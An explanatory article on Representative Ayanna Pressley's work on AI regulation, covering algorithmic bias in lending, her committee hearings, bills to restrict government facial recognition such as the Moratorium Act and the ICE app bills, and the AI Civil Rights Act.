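# Ayanna Pressley on Algorithmic Bias and Surveillance in the Debate over AI Regulation

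## Pressley's case against biased and unaccountable AI

Ayanna Pressley is a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives for the Massachusetts 7th district, which includes Somerville and parts of Boston and Cambridge. She spent eight years on the Boston City Council before entering Congress in 2019 as the first woman of color elected there from Massachusetts. According to her office, she sits on the Financial Services Committee, which handles banking, lending and housing, and the Oversight Committee, which examines the conduct of federal agencies. Most of her remarks on AI concern matters within the work of one of these committees, either a company that refuses someone a mortgage or an agency that watches people or cuts off a benefit.

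Two concerns divide American AI policy. The first is harm from systems already in use, such as software that points the police to the wrong man. The second is catastrophe from frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, which laws usually define by the computing power used to train them. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont spoke of a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl or a global pandemic, as Roll Call reported in *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The most severe form of this second concern is existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

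The two concerns call for different laws. A rule that applies only above a very high level of computing power binds a handful of developers. A lender's scoring software, which may be small and years old, falls far below that level. Pressley has worked almost entirely on harm from systems already in use.

### How bias enters a lending model

Pressley told a House hearing in December 2025 that AI can repeat and worsen existing harms because it is "trained on data that is already biased and by humans that have biases". Mortgage lending is an example of how that would work.

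An imaginary bank has ten years of loan applications from two neighbourhoods, one mostly white and one mostly Black. A thousand people applied from each, and in each group 800 would have repaid. The bank's loan officers approved 800 applicants from the white neighbourhood and 600 from the Black one. The bank then trains a model on these decisions to predict what its officers would have decided, so the model learns the 20-point gap in approvals as if it reflected a difference in creditworthiness.

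If the bank deletes race from the files, the model can still learn to use postcode as a stand-in for it. Among applicants with the same income, savings and debts, the officers refused people from the Black neighbourhood more often, so postcode helps to predict a refusal and the model learns to take points off for living there. The bank can delete postcode too, but a school, a former landlord or a type of bank account may carry some of the same information, and a model with hundreds of inputs can combine many weak predictors into a strong one.

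Once the bank starts using the model, the model's outputs become the next round of data. If it copies the officers' approval rates, it refuses 400 of the next thousand applicants from the Black neighbourhood. Since 800 of the thousand would have repaid and only 600 get a loan, at least 200 of those refused would have repaid. The bank can't find out which refusals were mistakes, because the people it refused never had a loan to repay. Training on repayment instead of on the officers' decisions would be a real improvement, but the bank would still have repayment records only for people it had lent to. Meanwhile, a family that cannot buy a home may build up less wealth, which would weaken its next application.

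The result is algorithmic bias, a systematic difference in how accurately or favourably an automated system treats different groups. It becomes algorithmic discrimination when it disadvantages people on a ground the law protects, such as race or sex. This can happen without anyone at the bank intending it, so a law that required proof of intent could fail to cover it. The doctrine of disparate impact is therefore very important, because it can make a practice unlawful for its unequal effects without proof of intent.

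"Repeat" is easier to defend here than "worsen". The imaginary model starts out exactly as unfair as the loan officers it copied. To do more damage than they did, it needs something extra, such as feedback from its own refusals or greater scale. An applicant turned down by one officer could once try another, but now every branch runs the same model. However, a biased model is easier to catch than a biased person if someone is required to check, because a bank can give the model the same application with a different postcode and see whether the score changes. It cannot run that test on a loan officer.

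### Three hearings

Pressley's questions to witnesses mainly concern who must examine AI systems and under what authority. At an Oversight subcommittee hearing on March 21, 2024, she asked Nicol Turner Lee, who directs the Center for Technology Innovation at the Brookings Institution, how AI threatens marginalized people in particular. Turner Lee began with secrecy, saying that people do not know which factors go into decisions about credit, housing or criminal justice, according to the transcript Pressley's office published as *Pressley Calls for Congress to Address Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). This problem is separate from bad data, because an applicant who never learns that her postcode counted against her cannot contest its use, whether or not the model was fair.

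Pressley then turned to the data, which she called "skewed, inaccurate, or unrepresentative". These faults need different fixes. If a system was trained on too few examples of some group, adding more should help. But more files from the imaginary bank would only train the model on the same pattern again.

At the time, she looked largely to the executive branch for a remedy. She argued that Congress's slowness had forced President Biden to set standards through his executive order on AI, and she called the charge that the White House had overreached "absurd". Turner Lee agreed that the order's steps were sufficient. But presidents can revoke executive orders, and Donald Trump revoked this one when he returned to office in January 2025.

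Two other moments in the exchange complicate Pressley's case. Her list of ways the first Trump administration had, in her telling, used AI against minorities and protesters included the arrests of Chinese Americans under the Justice Department's China Initiative. She offered no evidence in the hearing that software drove those arrests, and the example reads more like a complaint about the administration than about AI. Turner Lee, a friendly witness, had just spent a year and a half on a National Academies study of police facial recognition. When Pressley asked what Congress could add to the order, Turner Lee recommended privacy legislation and "guardrails" on the technology, but not necessarily the ban on government use that Pressley had backed for almost four years.

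By June 5, 2025, when the full Oversight Committee met on the government's own use of AI, Pressley's emphasis had moved from data to responsibility. She asked the security expert Bruce Schneier which employee, agency or board was in charge of preventing civil-rights violations as AI spread through the executive branch. "I don't believe there is one," Schneier replied. Pressley said nobody knows, because the task "is not in anyone's job description", according to the transcript her office released as *In Hearing, Pressley Emphasizes Need to Regulate AI* (2025). She said federal agencies had more than 2,000 AI use cases.

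That number alone is a weak measure of danger, since it counts a tool that summarises documents the same as one that flags a benefit claim. Her argument rests more on her examples, which all involve consequential decisions, meaning decisions that strongly affect a person's life. An algorithm that wrongly flags a mother could leave her child without a medicine. A family could lose its food aid. She argued that nothing stops the Department of Health and Human Services from using AI to help decide who receives Medicaid, food assistance or disability benefits, or the Justice Department from using racially biased algorithms to decide who leaves prison.

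"Nothing" is too strong. The Constitution forbids the federal government to discriminate intentionally by race, and people who lose Medicaid can appeal, however the decision was made. The example also blurs who is responsible for what. States make most individual Medicaid decisions, the Department of Agriculture oversees the main food-aid programme, and the Social Security Administration runs the main disability benefits. Her narrower point still holds, and these corrections may even strengthen it. An appeal comes after the harm, and a claimant who suspects an algorithm has to work out which state or federal agency was running it. Schneier's answer is decent evidence that no single office was responsible for the whole job, but one witness's belief does not establish that individual agencies had no safeguards.

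At the same hearing, Pressley attacked a provision in a Republican budget bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. In her view, if no federal official was responsible and the states could not act, companies would be experimenting on the public "with no oversight, no regulation, and no enforcement".

When Pressley made this argument in the Financial Services Committee on December 10, 2025, she had already introduced the AI Civil Rights Act with Senator Ed Markey and Representative Yvette Clarke. She asked five witnesses whether the law should prohibit AI that discriminates by race, gender or other factors. Four said yes. The fifth, Tal Cohen, described the principles that a highly regulated institution follows but did not answer yes or no, according to the transcript in *Pressley Calls for New Civil Rights Protections in the Age of AI* (2025), published by her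 office. She then asked another witness, Joshua Branch, whether companies should have to test algorithms before using them on the public. Branch agreed, and none of the others objected when she invited them to.

Silence after a yes-or-no question is weak evidence of consensus, since hardly anyone will defend discrimination in front of Congress. It is harder to agree on what counts as discrimination. Nicholas Stevens, the first to answer, brought up disparate impact unprompted, and a firm could support a ban on intentional discrimination but oppose one that covered unequal effects. Firms could also accept testing in principle but resist an outside tester, a public report or a fixed threshold for failure.

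Pressley told the committee that "one study", which she did not name, had found mortgage lenders 80% more likely to reject Black applicants than white applicants with the same qualifications. As she described it, the figure covers lenders' decisions whether a person or a program made them, so it is more relevant to the first step in the imaginary bank example, where unequal decisions become training data, than to what models do with that data. The strength of this evidence also depends on which qualifications the study could compare. If it lacked credit scores, for example, differences in those scores might explain part of the gap.

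Pressley also argued that action was needed then because the Trump administration had "gutted" the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the fair-housing enforcement office at the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), leaving fewer officials to enforce existing laws. In her own district, she said, life expectancy falls by 30 years and median household income by $50,000 over the roughly three miles between Cambridge and Roxbury. She blamed "intentional lawmaking" and reasoned that if law produced the inequality recorded in the data, undoing it would take equally deliberate law.

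### Surveillance, 2019 to 2022

Pressley's work on AI began with facial recognition, years before she was asking about lending models. On July 25, 2019, she, Clarke and Representative Rashida Tlaib announced the No Biometric Barriers to Housing Act. Ayanna Pressley's office, in *Reps. Pressley, Clarke & Tlaib Announce Bill Banning Facial Recognition* (2019), called it the first federal bill to restrict the use of biometric technology on tenants. The bill would have barred owners of certain federally assisted rental units from using facial recognition (software that compares face images to verify an identity or search a database for a match) or other biometric recognition anywhere on the property. It would also have required HUD to report within a year on known uses over the previous five years. ProPublica's record of the *No Biometric Barriers to Housing Act of 2019* lists Clarke as sponsor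 and ten cosponsors, all Democrats, and shows no action after the bill was referred to the Financial Services Committee, on which Pressley served. The three reintroduced the bill in 2021 and again on April 29, 2025. The U.S. Congress' *No Biometric Barriers to Housing Act of 2025* (2025) shows that the 2025 bill was referred to the same committee.

She got further with amendments. On February 4, 2022, the House passed the America COMPETES Act, a large bill on science and technology, with two of her provisions on AI and biometrics. The first would have required the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to report on how biometric identification affects marginalized groups. The second would have required the National Institute of Standards and Technology to set up an office to study bias in AI and publish guidance on reducing disparate impacts. Ayanna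 Pressley's office celebrated the vote in *House Passes COMPETES Act with Key Pressley Amendments* (2022), but House passage alone did not make either provision law. Neither would have barred anyone from using the technology, which probably made them easier to pass than a ban.

Five days later, Pressley, Representative Pramila Jayapal and Senators Markey and Jeff Merkley wrote to the Departments of Homeland Security, Justice, Defense, the Interior, and Health and Human Services, urging them to stop using facial recognition. This included Clearview AI's tool, which reportedly lets a user upload a stranger's photograph and get back other pictures and personal details from the internet. The lawmakers said such tools misidentify people in vulnerable communities more often. They added that the danger goes "beyond the tools' inaccuracy issues", a phrase Pressley's office quoted in *Pressley, Jayapal,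 Markey, Merkley Urge Federal Agencies to End Use of Clearview* (2022). Police already watch Black, Brown and immigrant neighbourhoods more closely, so a new surveillance tool will probably reduce privacy more for people there, even if it never wrongly matches images of two different people.

This second complaint helps explain why Pressley asks for tests in one field and a halt in another. If a test shows that a lending model marks down applicants from a particular postcode, the bank can fix the model. But accuracy tests can't resolve an objection to being watched, and a more accurate system would make the surveillance more effective.

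### What Pressley means by a moratorium

Pressley supports a moratorium on facial recognition but opposes one on state AI laws. The first would ban government use of the technology until a legislature expressly authorises it. Ayanna Pressley's office (2023) announced the latest version of that bill in March 2023. The second, the kind in the 2025 budget bill, is a federal bar on states making or enforcing their own AI laws.

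In March 2026, Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a moratorium on building or expanding AI data centers until specified safeguards become law. The bill text quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers* would keep the moratorium in place until Congress passed comprehensive AI legislation that expressly ended it. In November 2026, Pressley listed "halting data centers" among her priorities for the new Democratic majority, according to Fox News' *‘Squad’ member announces ‘Majority Priorities’ including reparations, abolishing ICE after blue wave* (2026).

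Her positions look less contradictory in light of what happens while Congress does nothing. A halt on facial recognition or data centers delays the technology, while a halt on state laws lets companies carry on and leaves the public waiting for protection. Pressley has complained since at least 2024 that Congress is slow, and she consistently prefers to delay the technology rather than the protection.

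### Her record on frontier risk

Searches of recent news found no statement by Pressley on frontier models, superintelligence or existential risk, but that is not evidence that she dismisses the subject. In September 2026 ten House members, led by Lori Trahan, a fellow Massachusetts Democrat, and Don Beyer of Virginia, pressed House leaders to act on recent AI incidents before "true catastrophes occur". *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026), published by Trahan's office, does not list Pressley among the signers, but more than 400 other members are also absent from the list.

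Pressley gave the broadest list of dangers in her three hearings in March 2024, when she warned of lost privacy, political violence and disinformation. Her favoured policy, having companies test an algorithm before they use it on the public, resembles a proposal for frontier AI. The bill that Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced in September 2026 would make developers of advanced AI obtain federal approval before public deployment. Her tests would check for unequal refusals, while the federal review would check for capabilities such as helping someone design a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon.

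## Should government use of facial recognition be banned?

Pressley has backed a ban since June 25, 2020, when she, Jayapal, Markey and Merkley introduced the first Facial Recognition and Biometric Technology Moratorium Act. Although the bill is called a moratorium, its ban has no time limit, as Common Dreams' *Congress Introduces Legislation That Effectively Bans Law Enforcement Use of Facial Recognition* (2020) noted. The sponsors reintroduced the bill in June 2021, according to Biometric Update's *US federal lawmakers reintroduce biometric surveillance moratorium*, and again on March 7, 2023, when the U.S. Congress record listed Pressley as an original cosponsor of Jayapal's House bill. The Lobby News' *Facial Recognition and Biometric Technology Moratorium Act of 2023* shows no action on that bill after its referral to committee, and the bill lapsed in January 2025. The sponsors do not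 appear to have reintroduced it in the 2025–26 Congress.

### What the Moratorium Act would do

The *Facial Recognition and Biometric Technology Moratorium Act of 2023*, a bill introduced in the U.S. Congress, would bar any federal agency or official, including contractors, from acquiring, possessing, accessing or using a "biometric surveillance system" in the United States. The term covers software that recognises people by face, voice, gait or another fixed trait observed from a distance, either live or from a recording or photograph. It also covers software that analyses a face or body to infer someone's emotions, associations, activities or location. Fingerprints and palm prints are exempt.

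The ban covers information from systems that others run, so the FBI could not avoid it by asking a city police force or Clearview AI to do the search. It would also end federal face checks on travellers at airports and borders. It would not affect what agencies do abroad or what private companies do anywhere, so a shop could still scan its customers.

Only an Act of Congress could lift the ban, and under the bill that Act would have to name the permitted users, the type of biometric, and the allowed and prohibited purposes. It would also have to include rules on keeping and sharing data, minimum accuracy standards, and accuracy rates by gender, skin color and age. It would need protections for due process, privacy, free speech and equity, and a way to enforce all these requirements. A later Congress could still pass a looser law, because one Congress can't bind the next.

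The bill has no exception for a warrant or an emergency, so a judge could not authorise federal agents to search for a kidnapped child's face. A research exemption would let the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) keep testing commercial systems.

The bill uses federal funding to press states and cities to restrict facial recognition. Starting with the first fiscal year after enactment, a state or local government could receive Byrne grants, a federal source of funds for local policing, only if it was complying with a law or policy "substantially similar" to the federal ban. A police force could keep using the software if it went without the grant. The bill would leave stricter local bans in place.

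The bill's exclusion of evidence is narrower than its sponsors' summary suggests. Office of Rep. Ayanna Pressley's *Pressley, Jayapal, Markey, Merkley Lead Colleagues on Bill to Ban Government Use* (2023) describes a bar on unlawfully collected information in "any judicial proceedings". The bill itself applies the bar to the federal government, so a county prosecutor could still use a match from local police. Courts would face a harder question if an unlawful match led agents to a house where they found a stolen gun, because the wording leaves unclear whether the gun would count as information "obtained in violation" of the Act.

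Anyone harmed by a violation could sue the federal government for damages, including punitive damages, or for a court order to stop the violation. State attorneys general could sue on their residents' behalf, and officials who broke the law could face anything from retraining to dismissal. But a person would first have to discover that an agency had searched for their face, and the bill doesn't require agencies to tell them.

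### Two separate arguments for a ban

Supporters of the bill object to facial recognition's unequal errors and its use for surveillance, the same two complaints made in the 2022 letter on Clearview AI. Pressley made both in 2023, when she called the technology "faulty" and said the government "has no business spying on its civilians".

More accurate software weakens the argument about errors but strengthens the one about surveillance. An officer who wanted to know who had attended a protest once had to recognise people or ask around, which limited how many people the police could watch. With facial recognition and a database of driving-licence photographs, the officer needs only a picture of the crowd. India McKinney of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that endorsed the bill, called government face surveillance harmful "even under strict regulations or if the technology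 was 100% accurate". Error rates are much easier to measure than the number of people who would stay away from a protest because of the cameras, so most of the evidence in this dispute concerns errors.

### How often the software is wrong

Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru made unequal error rates widely known with *Gender Shades* (2018). They tested commercial products from Microsoft, IBM and Face++ that classify faces as male or female, using photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The products were wrong about at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men, but the worst of them was wrong about 34.7% of darker-skinned women. They did not test matching software, which identifies people. Their results were a good reason to test it too, but not evidence of how it would perform.

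In 2019, Patrick Grother, Mei Ngan and Kayee Hanaoka of NIST tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on about 18 million photographs of more than 8 million people, taken from mugshots, visa and immigration applications and border crossings. They counted false matches, in which an algorithm wrongly matches images of two different people. In one-to-one comparisons, where software checks a claimed identity, many algorithms gave false matches 10 to 100 times as often for Asian and African American faces as for white ones. In one-to-many searches of a database, which police use to look for an unknown suspect, African American women had the highest false match rates. The results varied enormously by developer, though, and some of the most accurate search algorithms showed little or no difference between groups.

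In its 2023 announcement, Rep. Ayanna Pressley's office said that facial recognition misidentified Black, Brown and Asian people at "up to 100 times" the rate for white men. The figure appears to be NIST's result for one-to-one matching. It is defensible as the top of a range, but it could be far too high for the software that a particular police force uses.

Algorithms have improved a lot since 2019, and NIST now tests them continuously. In 2024 a committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, concluded that false matches in widely used systems were still more common for Black people and some other groups, though rare in absolute terms.

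A hypothetical example shows how both parts of that conclusion can be true. Police run 10,000 searches each for people in group A and people in group B. None of these people is in the database, so any match is false. At a false-match rate of 0.1% per search for A and 1% for B, the software produces 10 false matches in A and 100 in B. The developer then cuts both rates to a tenth, which leaves 1 false match in A and 10 in B. The improvement prevents 99 false matches, 90 of them in group B, but a search for someone in B is still ten times as likely to produce a false match.

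The absolute numbers seem the better guide to whether a ban's benefits outweigh its drawbacks, since nobody gains if group A's errors rise to match group B's. But the ratio shows which group bears more of the remaining errors, and uneven policing can widen the difference. If police run 30,000 searches in group B and 10,000 in group A, even the improved software produces 30 false matches in B and 1 in A.

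Real police searches can be worse than this example, which assumes that the software returns only faces that score above some threshold. Many police systems return a ranked list of the closest faces, however weak the resemblance. If the culprit isn't in the database, everyone on that list is innocent, and a larger database will tend to contain closer lookalikes. The outcome then depends on the people who read the list.

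### Wrongful arrests

In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, in front of his wife and daughters for a watch theft he had not committed, and held him for about 30 hours. The state police had run a blurry image from the shop's video through facial recognition software, which returned Williams's old driving-licence photograph. Detectives put the photograph in a line-up, and a security contractor who had seen the theft only on video picked Williams.

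The line-up added almost nothing to the evidence against Williams, though it looked like independent confirmation. The software had selected him because he resembled the man in the video, so a witness who compared the line-up with the same video was likely to choose him too.

Three years later Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking, again after a match and a photo line-up. The "recent case in Maryland" in Pressley's 2023 announcement is probably that of Alonzo Sawyer, whom police jailed in 2022 over an attack on a bus driver. In New York in 2025, police arrested Trevis Williams although he was about eight inches taller than the man the victim had described. By January 2025 the Washington Post had counted at least eight wrongful arrests nationwide, most of them of Black people.

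That is a small number beside the many thousands of searches American police run. It is also a minimum, because suspects often never learn that software first suggested their names. The known cases show how these mistakes happen, but calculating a proper error rate would require knowing how many arrests followed a match and how many of those were mistaken, and police forces do not routinely publish either figure.

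### The case against a ban

Police organisations begin their case for facial recognition with crimes it helps to solve. In June 2018 a man killed five people at the Capital Gazette newspaper in Maryland and would not give his name. Fingerprint checks were slow, so police used facial recognition to identify him. The International Association of Chiefs of Police catalogues such uses and argues for clear policies and public explanation. A federal ban with no emergency exception looks hard to defend in such a case, although the police already had the suspect in custody and would presumably have identified him eventually.

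New York's police department has published larger numbers for 2019, when its detectives made 9,850 requests for facial recognition and got 2,510 possible matches, including 68 in murder cases. But a possible match is only a lead, and the figures do not show how many led to a conviction or how many cases detectives would have solved anyway. Thaddeus Johnson and colleagues (2024) compared 268 US cities between 1997 and 2020 and found that felony violence and homicide fell after police adopted the technology, without a rise in racial disparities in arrests for violence. This is the best evidence in favor of police use, but one such study should not settle the matter, because cities chose when to adopt the technology and some may have changed other things about their policing at the same time.

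The industry mainly argues that bias is a problem with older or weaker products. Michael McLaughlin and Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that opposes bans, argued in *The Critics Were Wrong* (2020) that NIST's data showed no detectable racial gap in the best search algorithms. The Security Industry Association, which represents companies that sell the technology, cites later NIST tests in which leading algorithms were more than 99% accurate for Black and white men and women. Both groups are right that "facial recognition is biased" is too crude a claim about 189 different algorithms. But police don't have to buy the best one, and a frame from a shop's ceiling camera is a much worse picture than a mugshot. A single accuracy figure can also combine missed matches, which lose police a lead, with false matches, which can get the wrong person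 jailed.

Police chiefs answer that a person always checks the result. The Major Cities Chiefs Association, whose members run the largest forces, recommends treating a match as a lead to investigate further and never as sufficient grounds for arrest. David White and colleagues (2015) tested how well people make such checks. They gave participants a photograph and a short list of similar faces selected by passport software, and asked them to pick the matching person or say that nobody matched. The participants got more than half of the adult faces wrong. Passport officers who used the system at work did no better than students, but specially trained examiners did better than both by 20 percentage points. So human review can catch errors if the reviewers have the right skills, but an ordinary detective's glance at the screen is weak protection, particularly because the software has already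 picked out the faces that are hardest to tell apart.

### Rules in place of a ban

The opponents' remaining proposal is to regulate the technology, which some of Pressley's allies are trying to do. LegiScan's *Facial Recognition Act of 2025* lists six Democratic sponsors, including Ted Lieu of California and Yvette Clarke, who worked with Pressley on the housing bill. Pressley is not a sponsor. According to AGORA's *Facial Recognition Act*, the 2023 version would have required court orders, accuracy and bias tests, audits and public notice, and forbidden arrests based on facial recognition alone.

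The word "alone" weakens that last rule. Detroit's detectives could have said they had more than a match against Williams, because a witness had also picked him from a line-up. When the city settled his lawsuit in 2024, it agreed to a stricter rule that requires police to have independent evidence before arresting someone picked from a line-up that directly follows a facial recognition search. A rule like this deals with the known path to wrongful arrest much better than a general promise of human review, and it would still let police use the technology in an emergency.

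The National Academies committee took a similar middle position. It treated poor performance and misuse of accurate systems as separate problems that need different solutions. It doubted that a total ban was practical or that everyone would want one, and instead recommended federal standards, training and limits on particular uses. Nicol Turner Lee, who worked on that study, also favored guardrails when Pressley questioned her in March 2024, and she saw some bipartisan support for them, according to a transcript from Pressley's office.

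Pressley had a point about bipartisan interest. Republican Andy Ogles of Tennessee introduced *H.R. 3782* (2025) in the U.S. Congress to stop the federal government from using facial recognition to verify identity. Republican senators Ted Cruz and Roger Marshall joined Markey and Merkley in a letter about face scans at airport security, and the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general then opened an audit, according to Biometric Update's *Lawmakers target TSA facial recognition expansion*. Objections to surveillance win support from both parties more easily than objections to racial bias, and they can lead to proposals nearly as strict as Pressley's.

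### Mobile Fortify

Guardrails work only if agencies follow them, and Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has become the main test of whether they would. Its officers use a phone app called Mobile Fortify to photograph a person's face or fingerprints in the street. Biometric Update's *Lawmakers move to rein in ICE's use of mobile facial recognition* explained that the app determines the person's identity and immigration or citizenship status using Customs and Border Protection (CBP) systems, including one that verifies travellers. ICE began using the app while it was still in beta testing, according to House Homeland Security Committee Democrats' *Mobile Fortify Fact Sheet*. People cannot opt out, and ICE keeps the data for 15 years, according to EPIC (2026), a privacy group that wants a ban.

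Both arguments for a ban are stronger here than in an ordinary police investigation. A traveller at passport control usually has a document that can expose a false match, but someone stopped on the way to work may not. Representative Bennie Thompson of Mississippi, the top Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, says ICE claims that a result from the app can be enough evidence to detain someone for possible deportation. If so, the agency has dropped the rule that police chiefs cite as their main safeguard. An accurate app would create the other problem, because agents could use it to identify any bystander who filmed them during a raid.

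Thompson responded with the *Realigning Mobile Phone Biometrics for American Privacy Protection Act*, introduced in Congress on January 15, 2026. It would give the Secretary of Homeland Security 30 days to write standards allowing Mobile Fortify, the related app Mobile Identify and any successor apps only at ports of entry. CBP offered Mobile Identify to state and local police until December 2025. The bill would bar the department from sharing the apps with other agencies and require it to disable copies on outside devices. The department would also have to destroy existing images and fingerprints of US citizens immediately, and new ones from ports of entry within 12 hours.

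The bill is narrow. ICE could still run a face from a protest video through a different product on an office computer. Noncitizens' data would stay in the files, and the department would need to know who was a citizen before deciding which images to destroy. The bill also gives people no right to sue.

The *ICE Out of Our Faces Act*, a bill Markey and Jayapal announced in February 2026, goes much further. It would bar ICE, CBP, their contractors and local officers deputised for immigration work from using any facial, voice or gait recognition, even at ports of entry. The agencies would have 30 days to delete all the data they had collected for such systems, whoever it belonged to. Its limits on evidence and its right to sue closely follow the Moratorium Act. The older bill exempts all fingerprints, but this one exempts only those "not ascertained from a distance", so it might ban the prints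 that Mobile Fortify takes with a phone camera.

On the evidence about errors alone, there is a strong case for Thompson's approach, which would stop street use of an app still in testing and keep face checks where officers can compare the result with a passport. It would do much less to limit surveillance, because the agencies would keep their other tools. The wider ban also has a drawback, because CBP would lose face comparison at the border, where it can help catch someone travelling on another person's passport. The sponsors' case in Office of Rep. Pramila Jayapal's *Markey, Jayapal, Merkley, Wyden Introduce Bill to Ban ICE and CBP Use* (2026) focuses on agents who track protesters and scan people in the street, with little about passport control.

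Neither bill has advanced far. Biometric Update expected Thompson's to fail in committee for lack of Republican votes, and Modern Action lists referral to a border-security subcommittee as the latest action on Jayapal's. Both will lapse if they have not passed when this Congress ends in January 2027, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

Pressley had cosponsored neither bill by mid-April 2026. She is not among the five original cosponsors of Thompson's bill, and the Congressional Record (2026) shows that Jayapal introduced hers alone. Neither bill appears among the cosponsorships in GovInfo's *PRESSLEY, AYANNA (a Representative from Massachusetts)*, an index of her work in Congress that year. She may have signed on later, since Quiver Quantitative's *H.R. 7363* counts nine sponsors for Jayapal's bill without naming them. The lack of a recorded cosponsorship is weak evidence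 that she objects to either bill. The same index shows that she cosponsored a bill to end the detention and electronic monitoring of immigrants, and the Moratorium Act she backed in 2023 would have covered every federal agency, including ICE.

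## From the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights to the AI Civil Rights Act

For lending, hiring and public benefits, Pressley wants tests and legal rights instead of a ban. Most of those ideas appeared in the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published in October 2022. The *Blueprint* covers any automated system, however simple, that could meaningfully affect people's rights, opportunities or access to essential services. It sets out five principles, with examples of the harm each is meant to prevent.

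The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights says that automated systems should be safe and effective. It cites a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that hundreds of hospitals had adopted. An independent study found that the model performed worse than its designer claimed and wore staff out with false alarms. The Blueprint also says that systems should not discriminate, and describes a lending model that was much more likely to charge people who had attended historically Black colleges a higher price to refinance a student loan, even after controlling for other credit factors. It adds that people should have privacy and some control over their data. In one of its examples, a public housing authority installed facial recognition at its entrances to help the police, and video of both residents and visitors was sent to them.

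People should know when a system affects them and why it reached its result. A lawyer whose older, disabled client had lost Medicaid home care could not find out why until a witness revealed in court that the state had adopted a new algorithm. Finally, people should be able to reach a human who can correct mistakes. One hospital's software confused a patient's medication history with her dog's, and she could not get pain relief. Even after she tracked down the cause, her doctors were afraid to override the system.

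According to a disclaimer near the front, the Blueprint is "non-binding" and "does not constitute U.S. government policy", so it did not require the housing authority to remove its cameras.

### The rules for federal agencies

Biden's executive order of October 30, 2023, gave some of these ideas force inside the government. The order was much broader than the Blueprint. It required developers of large AI models to share safety tests with the government and called for action on civil rights and jobs, according to Lawfare. A year later, the White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024) counted more than a hundred completed actions. Trump revoked the order in January 2025 and then told officials to review everything agencies had done under it and to revise two memos on the government's own AI, according to the Federal Register (2025).

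The revised rules kept more of Biden's approach than the revocation suggested. In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget issued a memo on "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects on someone's rights, safety or access to services. The memo presumes that AI is high-impact if it decides who gets benefits, screens job applicants or informs parole decisions. Before using such a system, an agency must test it and write an impact assessment, which someone outside the development team must review. The agency must then monitor the system and, "when appropriate", offer people a human review and a chance to appeal.

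Every agency must also have a chief AI officer to oversee these safeguards. In June 2025, Bruce Schneier told Pressley that he didn't believe anyone was in charge of preventing civil-rights violations. The deadline for naming the officers had passed three days earlier, so each agency should already have had an official responsible for much of that work. But the same official must also promote the use of AI, and can waive a safeguard that would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations".

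Agencies had until April 3, 2026 to apply the safeguards or stop using the system. The results were uneven, according to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The Department of Veterans Affairs reported compliance for 90 high-impact systems. The Energy Department reclassified two of its systems as not high-impact, which exempted them. The Departments of Justice, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services had posted no updated inventories and did not answer questions. The year before, Pressley had drawn her examples, benefits and release from prison, largely from Health and Human Services and Justice.

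The words "principal basis" give agencies a way to avoid the stricter rules. In August 2026 the government's personnel office advised that AI used to help evaluate job applicants probably falls outside those rules, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). If a model ranks a thousand applicants and a manager reads only the top fifty, the model has in effect rejected the other 950, but an agency could argue that the manager made the decision.

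AI-specific purchasing rules were due to take effect on October 19, 2026, according to *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026). The memo on high-impact AI does not help people turned down by a private bank or employer, and a later administration can rewrite it.

### What the AI Civil Rights Act would require

A statute could bind private companies and would be much harder to undo. Markey first introduced the AI Civil Rights Act in September 2024, but it died in committee, according to Government Executive's *Democrats bring back AI civil rights bill*. He and Clarke reintroduced it on December 2, 2025, with Pressley, Jayapal and Summer Lee of Pennsylvania as House co-leads. *Jayapal, Markey, Clarke, Lee Reintroduce AI Civil Rights Act* (Office of Rep. Pramila Jayapal, 2025) lists Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House office that produced the Blueprint,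 among the endorsers.

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025* (2025) covers algorithms that affect jobs, education, housing, utilities, health care, credit, insurance, criminal justice, elections and government benefits. Unlike the federal memo, it covers software that only "facilitates human decision making", so a bank could not avoid the bill's requirements by having an employee approve the software's decision.

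The Act would ban algorithmic discrimination, including disparate impact. If an algorithm produced unequal results for a protected group, the company would have to show that the practice was necessary for a substantial and legitimate purpose. Even then, the practice would be unlawful if an alternative could serve that purpose with a less unequal effect. A court would normally judge the algorithm as a whole, so a plaintiff would not have to identify which input caused the gap. The protected traits include race, sex, immigration status, limited English and income level, though a company could still consider whether someone can afford what it sells.

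The Act leaves a serious gap in who must comply. Its duties fall on developers and "deployers", defined as those who use an algorithm "for a commercial act". It would therefore bind a company that sold eligibility software to a state Medicaid office, but probably not the office itself.

| Blueprint principle | What the Act would make binding | What it postpones or leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Safe and effective systems | Evaluation before use and every year after | An outside audit, unless the company finds that harm is plausible or has occurred |
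| No algorithmic discrimination | A ban that includes unjustified unequal effects | Most direct use by government agencies |
| Data privacy | Disclosure of the kinds of personal data used | Any general right to refuse collection, and general limits on surveillance |
| Notice and explanation | A public disclosure and a short notice | Individual explanations, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would only study |
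| Human alternatives | Nothing until the FTC writes rules | The right to opt out or appeal, with rules due within two years |

GBH News reported that the bill would give people a right to appeal an AI-based decision to a human. The sponsors intend this, but under the bill's text the FTC would decide when the right applies.

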